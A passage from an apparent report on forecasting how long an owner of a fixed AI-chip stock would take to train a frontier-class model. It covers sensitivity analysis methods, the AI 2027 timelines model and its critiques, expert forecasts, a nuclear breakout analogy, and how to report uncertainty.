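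Combining all the pessimistic values into a worst case would be a mistake. The five factors multiply to 25, which would stretch the run to almost 23 years, but if the inputs are independent, the chance that all five are at least that unfavourable is about one in three million.

### What better information is worth

Learning the exact number of chips would reduce the factor only from 4.8 to 4.5 and move the 95th percentile from October 2031 to July 2031. Learning the exact bar would cut the factor to 3.0, with a range from October 2027 to March 2030. The difference is this large because the calculation squares the ranges before adding them, so an input with a small range adds very little to a sum that already includes a large one.

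A forecaster can settle part of the uncertainty about the bar without new evidence, by choosing a definition. Treaty drafters, for example, might only want to know when the owner will have performed 5 × 10^26 operations. That question removes the uncertainty about the bar and the owner's methods, so the factor falls to 2.4 and the range runs from October 2027 to August 2029. The stock's share of the variance rises from 7% to 22%. A better chip count is therefore more useful to someone enforcing a compute limit than to someone forecasting capability.

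The variance shares, and therefore the ranking of inputs, also depend on the ranges that the forecaster chose. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that the share of training compute that went to the largest model varied from 0.46 in 2020 to 0.1 in 2024. Its forecast draws future values from a wider range, 0.05 to 0.5, or a factor of about 3.2 either way, because there are so few past years of data. If the final-run share had a range that wide around this owner's 50%, it would become the largest source of uncertainty at 40%, ahead of the bar at 37%, and the overall factor would rise to 6.1. The comparison is loose, since a single owner committed to one model has more control over its chips than an industry does.

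Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, warn that when an honest calculation gives an inconveniently wide result, modellers may "massage" the inputs until it narrows. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. Forecasters can reduce the temptation to adjust their ranges by fixing them before calculating any dates.

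One input also dominates in a much more elaborate model. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing and a fixed number of researchers, and finds that it does in 49% of his simulations. Learning how fast AI systems become more efficient in their use of compute would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, and learning all the other inputs would resolve 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between the inputs. Published estimates also disagree most about efficiency progress, by about a factor of ten. Efficiency progress is closely related to the algorithmic adjustment here, so a factor of 2 may be too narrow for an owner whose access to new methods is unclear.

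### Replacing the algebra with random draws

Adding logarithms works only if the model consists entirely of multiplication and division. Monte Carlo simulation, which also produced the ranges for chip counts, does not have this restriction. The forecaster sorts the simulated dates to find the percentiles. With 10,000 random draws of the inputs, the 500th date is the 5th percentile, the 5,000th is the median and the 9,500th is the 95th percentile.

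*Measured from the feed* (2026), a model of the computing that AI video generation needs, uses 10,000 draws and the same random seed for its main scenarios and sensitivity tests. A seed is the number that starts the random generator, so anyone who uses the same seed and code gets the same draws. Reusing the draws also ensures that differences between scenarios come from the scenarios themselves rather than chance.

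Ten thousand draws are enough for the early dates but leave some noise in the late ones. In the worked model, the standard error is between one and two days for the 5th percentile, four days for the median, and about a month for the 95th percentile. A hundred thousand draws would reduce the error for the 95th percentile to about ten days, and would take a laptop hardly any time because the formula is so simple.

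Several corrections are easier to make by simulation than by algebra. A lognormal distribution for the final-run share produces impossible values, above 100%, in one draw in twenty. Capping the share at 100% moves the 5th percentile by only about two days. Preparation, ramp and testing also will not take exactly 165 days. Letting them vary by a factor of 2 either way moves the 5th percentile about two and a half weeks earlier and the median about three weeks later.

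A simulation can include events that either happen or don't, such as the errors that, according to Sevilla and colleagues, sometimes force developers to discard half-finished runs. A one-in-five chance of losing half a run this way would make the median about four weeks later and the 95th percentile six months later, in April 2032.

### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest sensitivity test, the analyst sets every input to its median, moves one input to the low and then the high end of its range, and records the results. The analyst repeats this for each input and draws the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. This chart is called a tornado diagram because of its funnel shape.

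| Input | Run time when only this input changes | Variance share (logarithms) | First-order index (days) | Total index (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 110 to 992 days | 49% | 38% | 60% |
| Final-run share | 165 to 661 days | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| Algorithmic adjustment | 165 to 661 days | 20% | 13% | 27% |
| Stock | 220 to 496 days | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Utilisation | 236 to 463 days | 5% | 3% | 7% |

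The tornado test ranks the inputs correctly here but understates the overall uncertainty. Its longest run is 992 days, while one in twenty simulated runs takes more than 1,580 days because several inputs can be unfavourable at once.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) calls this the most popular kind of sensitivity test in the literature and uses geometry to argue against it. All possible combinations of inputs can be pictured as a cube with the medians at its centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within a ball that just fits inside the cube. With three inputs, the ball fills about half the cube. With ten, Saltelli and colleagues calculate that it fills 0.25%. With the five inputs here, it would fill 16%.

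The argument is decisive for a model that nobody understands, but much weaker for this one. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models known to be linear, and here the logarithm of run time is exactly linear in the logarithms of the inputs. Changing one input by a given factor always changes the run time by that factor, whatever the values of the other inputs. Testing one input at a time becomes unreliable once the model includes a choice, a limit or a chance that the run never finishes.

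### Screening many inputs

A detailed model might have fifty inputs, perhaps including the date each building gets power and the failure rate of each type of chip. Most will hardly matter, and Morris screening finds the ones that do with relatively few model runs. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* introduced this method, which repeats the one-at-a-time test from different random starting points. Each repetition gives one "elementary effect" per input, which is the change in the result divided by the change in that input.

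The analyst then calculates two numbers for every input. The average size of its effects, ignoring plus and minus signs, measures how much the input matters. The standard deviation of its effects shows whether its influence depends on the values of the other inputs or on its own starting value. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains that ignoring the signs was a later correction. The original average kept them, so an input that sometimes raised the result and sometimes lowered it could look unimportant because its effects cancelled.

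In the worked model, tripling the bar adds 661 days to the run if half the stock works on it, but 1,323 days if only a quarter does. The standard deviation of the bar's effect would therefore be large in days, but it is zero in logarithms because the effect is then the same at every starting point.

Each repetition of screening takes one model run per input, plus one more. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, apply it to a model of river flooding with eight inputs. Five repetitions took 45 runs and showed that three inputs had no influence on either of the results they studied, so they fixed those three and analysed the other five more closely. Morris used three or four repetitions, and later researchers have used 10 to 50. Ten repetitions for the five inputs here would take 60 runs, but screening is unnecessary with so few inputs and such a quick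 model.

### Dividing the variance

Screening ranks the inputs but doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from each. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) shows how to divide the uncertainty among the inputs and their interactions for almost any model with independent inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that input's true value. Its total index also includes every interaction between that input and the others. If the first-order indices add up to 1, the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input.

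The first-order indices add up to 1 for the logarithm of run time, where they equal the variance shares. For run time in days, they add up to only 0.72. The other 28% comes from interactions, because a high bar adds more days when few chips work on the run. The total indices add up to 1.32, since each interaction counts once for every input involved.

The calculation uses pairs of random draws. To find the indices for the bar, the forecaster draws two complete sets of inputs and calculates the run time three times:

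- with the first set, giving f;
- with the bar from the first set and everything else from the second, giving f′;
- with everything from the first set except the bar, which comes from the second, giving f″.

If the bar matters a great deal, f and f′ will be similar and f and f″ will differ. Over many trials,

**first-order index = (average of f × f′ − mean²) / variance**

**total index = average of (f − f″)² / (2 × variance)**

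*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends first-order indices for deciding which inputs deserve more research. If an input's total index is close to zero, the forecaster can fix that input at a typical value with little effect on the forecast. Utilisation has a total index of 7% here, so it could almost be fixed, but the range for a newcomer with new chips would need to be much wider than a factor of 1.4.

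Estimating sensitivity indices precisely takes many runs, which is a serious obstacle for a climate model but not for a chip forecast. Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's index with an uncertainty of 10% usually takes about 10,000 runs, although more evenly spaced draws can sometimes cut that by a factor of ten. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) gives at least 14,000 runs for a model with 12 inputs, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening needs.

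As a shortcut, the forecaster can fit a linear regression to the simulated results and estimate each input's share of the variance from its squared standardised coefficient. In the flood example, a regression on 100 runs explained 98% of the variation in the height of the overflow but only 70% of the variation in cost, which jumps when the river tops the dyke. If a regression on logarithms explains nearly all the variation in the forecast, these simple variance shares are good enough, but if it leaves a third unexplained, Sobol indices are worth computing.

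### Inputs that move together

So far each input has varied independently. Suppose instead that the bar and the algorithmic adjustment have a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms. The sum of squares then gains a term:

**2 × 0.5 × ln 3 × ln 2 = 0.76**

The factor rises from 4.8 to 6.0, and the 95th percentile moves to November 2032.

A positive correlation is plausible if the forecaster is unsure which capabilities count as frontier-class. A more demanding standard takes more compute, and fewer open models will have reached it, so the owner would have less to copy and would probably use less efficient methods. But the correlation could be negative, because larger runs tend to gain more from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that about a decade of improvements raised efficiency several thousandfold for large training runs but perhaps only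 20-fold for very small ones. With a correlation of −0.5, the factor falls to 3.7 and the 95th percentile to October 2030.

A forecaster who cannot decide on the sign of the correlation should run both cases. Assuming independence is also a choice, and it gives a result between the two.

Correlation also makes Sobol indices hard to interpret. With a correlation of 0.5, the first-order index is 65% for the bar and 48% for the adjustment, and the five indices add up to 137%. Learning the bar now also reveals something about the owner's methods, so the indices count some of the same information twice. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, study a remedy from game theory. An input's Shapley effect is the share of variance removed by learning it, averaged over every order in which the forecaster could learn the inputs one at a time. The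 effects are never negative and always add up to 100%. Here they are 47% for the bar, 30% for the adjustment, 15% for the final-run share, 5% for the stock and 4% for utilisation, which sum to 101% because of rounding.

### Changing the structure

All of these tests vary the inputs but keep the same formula. If the formula leaves out something important, every draw will be wrong in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested prominent forecasts of general AI that start from computing power. A forecaster can at least change the formula and see which forecast dates change. The next table does this using the worked model's inputs and the formulas from the theory section.

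| Structure | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Draws that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | August 2027 | May 2028 | October 2031 | None |
| Owner may wait; methods improve threefold a year | August 2027 | May 2028 | October 2029 | None |
| Chips fail at a rate of 0.1 a year | August 2027 | May 2028 | February 2033 | 0.6% |
| Chips fail at a rate of 0.2 a year | August 2027 | June 2028 | 2037 | 4% |
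| Owner may wait; chips fail at 0.1 a year | August 2027 | May 2028 | December 2029 | None |
| Bar rises fivefold a year | Never | Never | Never | 99% |
| Staff need at least two years | End of 2028 | End of 2028 | October 2031 | None |

Waiting helps only when the run would take more than about 11 months. The median run of 331 days is just under that, so the median date hardly changes. At the 95th percentile, the owner waits 17 months for better methods and then trains for 11, which saves two years.

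The time saved depends on the rate of progress. The 95th percentile is June 2030 if progress is twofold a year and February 2029 if it is sixfold, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. If a worldwide freeze on computing slowed progress as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with β equal to 1 and progress starting at threefold a year, the 95th percentile would be July 2030.

Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains in pretraining, on a log scale, to the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. The other improvements it counts combine to a gain of about 9.6-fold over roughly ten years, or 1.25-fold a year. At that rate, waiting to start training would not produce the model sooner, even at the 95th percentile. An owner who waited 17 months expecting smooth threefold progress might find that no important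 improvement had arrived.

Another generous assumption in the simulation is that the owner knows all the true values when it decides how long to wait. A real owner knows its own stock but not how much compute a frontier-class model will take, so it might start at once when waiting would have been better. If the forecaster gives even odds to an owner who waits the optimal time and one who never waits, the 95th percentile is August 2030. Drawing the structure at random in this way, along with the inputs, is usually better than picking one structure.

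The model also errs in the opposite direction, because it ignores progress during the preparation period. If 100 of the 165 days came before the run, and the owner used the best methods available when the run started, threefold annual progress would shorten the median run from 331 days to 245.

Chip losses mainly affect long runs. At a failure rate of 0.1 a year, the median run takes 16 days longer, while the run at the 95th percentile takes 16 months longer. At 0.2, a job that would need more than five years with every chip working can never finish, which happens in about 4% of draws. Waiting removes most of this risk, even though idle chips also fail. If the owner can wait, losses at a rate of 0.1 add only about two months at the 95th percentile. Chip failures and waiting interact, so testing each separately would misrepresent the effects of both.

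The owner rarely reaches the bar if it keeps rising. Suppose the frontier stands at 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2027 and keeps growing fivefold a year, a rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives. It then doubles during the 165 days in which the owner is not training. The owner can catch up only if its run would take no more than 40 days against the fixed bar, which happens in 1.3% of draws. That share is 2.6% if the frontier grows fourfold a year and 0.8% if it grows sixfold. The owner would need about 820,000 H100e for an even chance of catching up. The assumed starting point is probably also too low, since extrapolating from Grok 4 put the largest runs well above 5 × 10^26 FLOP by October 2026.

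If the threshold for a frontier-class model rises over time, the simulation has no median completion date, because most draws never reach one. Discarding those draws and averaging the rest would make it look as if the owner finishes quickly.

### When staff or data are the limit

More chips shorten the run but do not give the owner experienced engineers. One way to model this is to set a minimum time that the project would need even with unlimited chips, then use the longer of that minimum and the original model's time. The last row of the table assumes a minimum of two years. Staffing is then the limit in 71% of draws, and the 5th percentile and the median both fall at the end of 2028. Doubling the stock would raise that share to 90% but leave the median unchanged.

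When chips were the limit, half the uncertainty came from the bar, so the earlier advice was to investigate that. If staff are the limit, the forecaster would learn more from the team's record with large runs. The 95th percentile is the same in both cases, because a run that takes more than four years leaves plenty of time to train people.

AI systems could do some of the work. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another, so the tasks AI cannot do eventually limit total output, however much computing the owner has. Given how easily he assumes one task can substitute for another, AI that could perform half the tasks would raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the staff could do alone. If it could perform a fifth of them, the limit would be 1.8 times. His model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing for experiments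 or training, so it applies to the preparation, not the final run. An owner with few staff and capable AI might still shorten a two-year minimum considerably, but the chips to run that AI would have to come from the same fixed stock.

Data can be the limit in the same way. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 39 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model with 1.5 trillion parameters on 57 trillion tokens, 3.6 times as much text as Meta used. An owner with only Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens could use the same FLOP to train a model 13 times as large as Llama. But that model would probably be less capable than the bar is meant to represent, since performance depends on the amount and quality of the data.

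The forecaster can represent this shortage in two ways. If the owner will train on the text it has, the algorithmic adjustment should be greater than 1, because each FLOP achieves less. If the owner will collect or generate more text first, the minimum should include the time this takes, and any chips that generate the text reduce the share left for the final run. Including both effects in full would count the same shortage twice.

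## Outside tests of dated AI forecasts

The person who built a model can run all the sensitivity tests above, but may overlook mistakes that an outsider would catch. Few dated AI forecasts have had a thorough outside check. The best-documented case is the timelines model that the AI Futures Project released with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It combines uncertain inputs by simulation in much the same way, though it doesn't start from a fixed stock of chips.

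### The growth curve in the AI 2027 model

The model forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extrapolates the time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and another thought it would need ten years of work.

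The model gives similar weight to two growth curves. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes equally long. On the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

**T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α**

The total never exceeds T₀/α, which is 45 months here, however large n is. The superexponential curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon within 45 months from any starting point.

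In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* drew attention to a test in which a Reddit user cut the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The formula shows why the starting point matters so little. The times below leave out the model's allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

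| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

The date depends heavily on the 10% figure. The limit would be 90 months at 5% and 22.5 months at 20%. The simulation could not show this sensitivity because the original model fixed the figure at 10%, and a fixed input has a variance share of zero however much it affects the result. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, added a range in an update the following month.

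titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the 11 available data points. Both fitted about equally well, so past data could not settle which was right. One curve reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, when the other predicts a horizon of a few months.

### A bug, and the authors' reply

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025, which is a kind of hindcast. The model multiplies the speed of AI research by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and grows as AI improves. Run back to 2022, the factor fell to about 0.6, as if AI tools had then been slowing research down.

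The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) attributes this to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the factor above 1, but the code interpolated the whole factor. Halfway between 1.1 and his final value of 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing only the bug made the median date nine months later.

The median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the project made all the corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500.

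The project still defends the superexponential curve and now thinks it deserved more than its original 45% weight. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition. If a finite amount of computation can produce such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a good reason to expect faster growth eventually, but it doesn't show when the change begins or justify making each doubling 10% shorter than the last.

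Lifland tried to estimate, from his own coding experience, how much easier each doubling of task length is than the last. His answers implied about 7% when tasks grow from hours to weeks, and 30% when they grow from weeks to years. In the original formula, those figures would put the limit at 64 months and 15 months, respectively. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and the project's next model kept the same type of curve, with a median of 8%.

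The project also responded to the nanosecond test, arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a weaker AI would be on an earlier and slower part of the curve. This is reasonable, but it means that these two inputs, which are separate in the model, depend on each other.

Commentators disagreed about how closely a forecast has to match the past. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match, and the AI Futures Project gives limited weight to comparisons with past data because the data are few and noisy. After the bug fix, the superexponential curve matched the past much better, which the project attributes to luck, while the exponential curve matched the earliest points worse. A poor match doesn't refute a forecast, but the project acknowledges that running the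 model backwards would have revealed the bug before publication.

A different problem with the second version of the model was that its documentation showed a curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark, while the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by hand. The project says the curve informed those choices and has since made this clearer. Readers of any simulation should check that its inputs come from the evidence presented.

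### What the later model changed

By August 2026 the project had stopped relying on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds AI company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The project prefers uplift, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to automated coding.

In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, estimates that uplift is 2 today, the doubling time is five months and automated coding requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the required level to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

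The date now depends much less on the shape of a curve than on the present level of uplift, which could be measured better. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 for uplift would give 44 months, while the average of 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff would give 13.

Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that his estimates based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

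The earlier model also let better training methods take effect without counting the time needed to train a new model with them. The update adds that time, which slows the predicted progress after coding is automated. A forecast for a fixed stock of chips could easily make the same omission.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario expected some gain in six months and it took twelve, the pace for that prediction is 50%. They combined the predictions within each category, then combined the categories, and got an overall pace of 58 to 66%, or roughly 65%.

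Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a higher score, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which mostly grew as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower score because they consider compute less central to tracking AI progress. It makes sense to look at the compute predictions separately when forecasting what a stock of chips can do, since the overall score gives little information about them.

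The possible exception was the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, with very wide uncertainty, was that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. Grading this prediction therefore depends on numbers that the companies have not published. The scenario's boldest compute prediction, a model that AI Futures Project expects to take 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, is for 2027 and is still unresolved.

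Other predictions were too high or too low. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace on the project's published graph, which a coding error had made rise too fast in 2025. Forecasters who want their forecasts graded fairly later should save the simulation's actual output on the day they publish.

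In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace at 70 to 90% and used 75% for its forecast. The set of predictions had changed, so the rise from 65% doesn't show that progress sped up. The project removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, and left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. The authors graded their own forecasts in both rounds.

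If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The pace was measured while the whole industry was expanding, so it would be a poor guide for an owner whose computing doesn't grow.

### Two influential models without a systematic test

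Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) and Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff (2023) both estimate how much computation very advanced AI would require and when developers could supply it. They are prominent examples of the forecasts for which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found no systematic test. Language models drafted most of that review while humans directed and checked the work, and it isn't a systematic search of the literature, so it could have missed a test.

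The review recommends giving AI forecasts the same kind of scrutiny as climate and economic models. Testers would challenge the main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and keep comparing predictions with outcomes. They would work in several institutions and be independent of the companies whose future they were forecasting.

A second team could rebuild a chip forecast's model from its written description, without seeing the code. If the two versions gave different dates, one of them would contain a mistake or the description would be unclear. The team could then test the model on finished training runs, as in the earlier hindcast of run time, and record its predictions for runs still under way.

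A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra and Davidson had predicted spending and the price of computation fairly well. They had assumed that training methods would improve by 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a tripling each year. Over five years, that error alone would make the estimated compute requirement about 65 times too high.

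Alexander traces Cotra's figure mainly to one study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition model. Progress on that task was slow because researchers had already made the easy improvements. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. An early critic had warned that her elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses, although he focused on a different input.

According to the AI Futures Project, correcting some of the key inputs to Davidson's model would move its median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

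### Expert panels and judged inputs

When data are missing, forecasters often ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Another survey found errors in the opposite direction, so assuming faster progress than experts do may not make a forecast more accurate.

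Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The same people underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting on benchmarks isn't a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much. These results don't support a single correction for all expert judgements. A forecaster would do better to check how the same experts have done on the quantity in question.

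The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the forecaster's expertise. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Asking about the same milestone in different ways changed the answer by 10 to 15 years. Experts who are asked when a chip owner could train a "frontier-class" model therefore need a precise definition of that term.

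Individual specialists can also be far off. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's standard tasks. It now seems to be about 20 times longer.

The algorithmic adjustment in the worked simulation is largely a judgement. Widening its range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5 would raise the overall run-time factor from 4.8 to 8.4 and move the 95th percentile from October 2031 to early 2035. One specialist's mistake about a different quantity doesn't justify a factor of 5 here, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on how wide a range the forecaster gives a judgement.

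### Breakout estimates for Iran

Analysts have long made a similar calculation of Iran's nuclear breakout time, which usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The simplest version divides the enrichment work still required by the work the country's centrifuges can do in a year.

Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units (SWU), the measure of enrichment work. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, which each do about 0.9 SWU a year. At that rate, they would take about 13 months to produce enough for a bomb, close to the official estimate of about a year. Before the agreement, when Iran had more centrifuges and a larger stock of partly enriched uranium, American officials estimated two to three months.

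After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a level that takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. A chip forecast would change just as sharply if the chips' owner already had a partly trained model or could start from a strong open model.

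Published estimates also differed because they had different endpoints. In October 2013, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could produce enough uranium for a nuclear weapon in as little as 1 to 1.6 months. That same month, President Obama said Iran was a year or more from having a nuclear weapon. Both could have been right, because a country with enough uranium still has to build a working device.

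Estimates of how long that last step would take varied widely. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, said in March 2023 that Iran could produce the material in under two weeks and would need several more months to make a weapon. In June 2025, CNN reported an American intelligence assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target.

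If building the device took six months and began only once the material was ready, cutting breakout time from 12 months to 12 days would reduce the total from 18 months to a little over six. A 30-fold cut in breakout time, the calculated part, would shorten the whole project less than threefold. Starting both jobs together would shorten it further. Similarly, an owner of chips needs time for preparation before the final training run and for reinforcement learning and testing after it.

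The analogy with chips fails in several ways. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is roughly known and fixed, unlike the compute needed for a frontier-class model. International inspectors could measure Iran's declared uranium and count its centrifuges while they had access, but most estimates of chip stocks are indirect. A second bomb needs as much material as the first, while an owner can copy a finished model at almost no cost. Analysts can also predict the output of a given amount of enrichment much more accurately than the capabilities of a new model.

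### The kinds of error

The same kinds of error could affect a chip forecast.

| Kind of error | Example | Size | Equivalent in a chip forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly supported curve | AI 2027's superexponential growth | Infinite horizon within 45 months from any start | Assuming that an isolated owner's methods keep improving at the industry's rate |
| Coding mistake | AI 2027's research speed-up | 9 months | Applying a 16-bit utilisation figure to an 8-bit peak |
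| One wrong input | Algorithmic progress in Cotra's and Davidson's models | 65-fold after five years | The same input, or the final-run share |
| Different endpoints | Iran in 2013 | About a month or over a year | Quoting a run time as a time to model |
| Choice of scoring rule | AI 2027's grades for 2025 | 58% to 84% | Grading the chip count when the forecast was about capability |

The errors don't all push dates in the same direction. Corrections moved AI 2027's median 27 months later, while corrections to Davidson's model would move its median about ten years earlier. Lifland routinely makes his own forecasts later than his model's to allow for unknown mistakes, and he thinks this helped with AI 2027. There is little basis for shifting a new model's forecast earlier or later when it has no track record, so it is safer to widen the range on both sides.

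## Reporting the result and its uncertainty

The worked simulation gave a median finish date of May 2028 and a 90% range from August 2027 to October 2031. A forecaster in a hurry might report this as follows:

> A company with 100,000 AI chips could build a frontier model in about 16 months.

Nobody could score this forecast afterwards, because it gives no start date and doesn't define a frontier model. It also doesn't name the type of chip, and chips differ greatly in speed. "Could" might mean the earliest possible finish or the most likely one. A reader who took 16 months as the earliest would be badly misled, because the simulation gives a 30% chance of finishing within a year.

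*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by members of a research group, argues that training models well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips "for months or years at a time". That is precise enough to argue that such projects are large, but too vague for estimating a date. 900,000 chips running for three years would do about 80 times as much computation as 200,000 running for two months.

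A better report of the simulation would be longer:

> The owner has an estimated 100,000 H100e on 1 January 2027 (90% range 67,000 to 150,000). It has a 5% chance of finishing a frontier-class model by August 2027, a 50% chance by May 2028 and a 95% chance by October 2031. "Frontier-class" means reaching a named score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which should take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP with January 2027 methods. The forecast assumes that the owner starts at once, gets no more chips, does not obtain a stolen or partly trained model, and works without interruption. It leaves out chip failures. If chips failed at a rate of 0.1 a year, the owner would have a 0.6% chance of never finishing.

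With a moving bar, the report should begin with the 99% chance that the owner never reaches it.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for reporting uncertainty at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). A range always needs a probability, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it covers half the possibilities or nearly all of them. The middle value should be called a "central estimate", since "best estimate" may make people focus on it too much. One or two significant figures are usually enough. The simulation's exact median is 11 May 2028, but the range spans four years, so the day isn't meaningful.

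A forecast should also state the numerical probability before describing it in words. EFSA's scale of probability terms, adapted from one used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines "unlikely" as 10 to 33%. The 30% chance of finishing within a year is therefore "unlikely", and a treaty drafter who read only that word might ignore a risk of nearly one in three. Hart and colleagues also recommend giving a second threshold, because readers tend to focus on a single one. Here the forecaster could add that the chance of finishing within two years is 71%.

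### How readers react to ranges

Forecasters may worry that a four-year range will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

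In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single number, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence warning that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop for the sentence was statistically significant.

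In the second experiment, readers did not find the unemployment number clearly more uncertain when its range was four times as wide, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. A chip forecaster should therefore explain the width in plain terms, for instance by adding that the project could take less than eight months or nearly five years.

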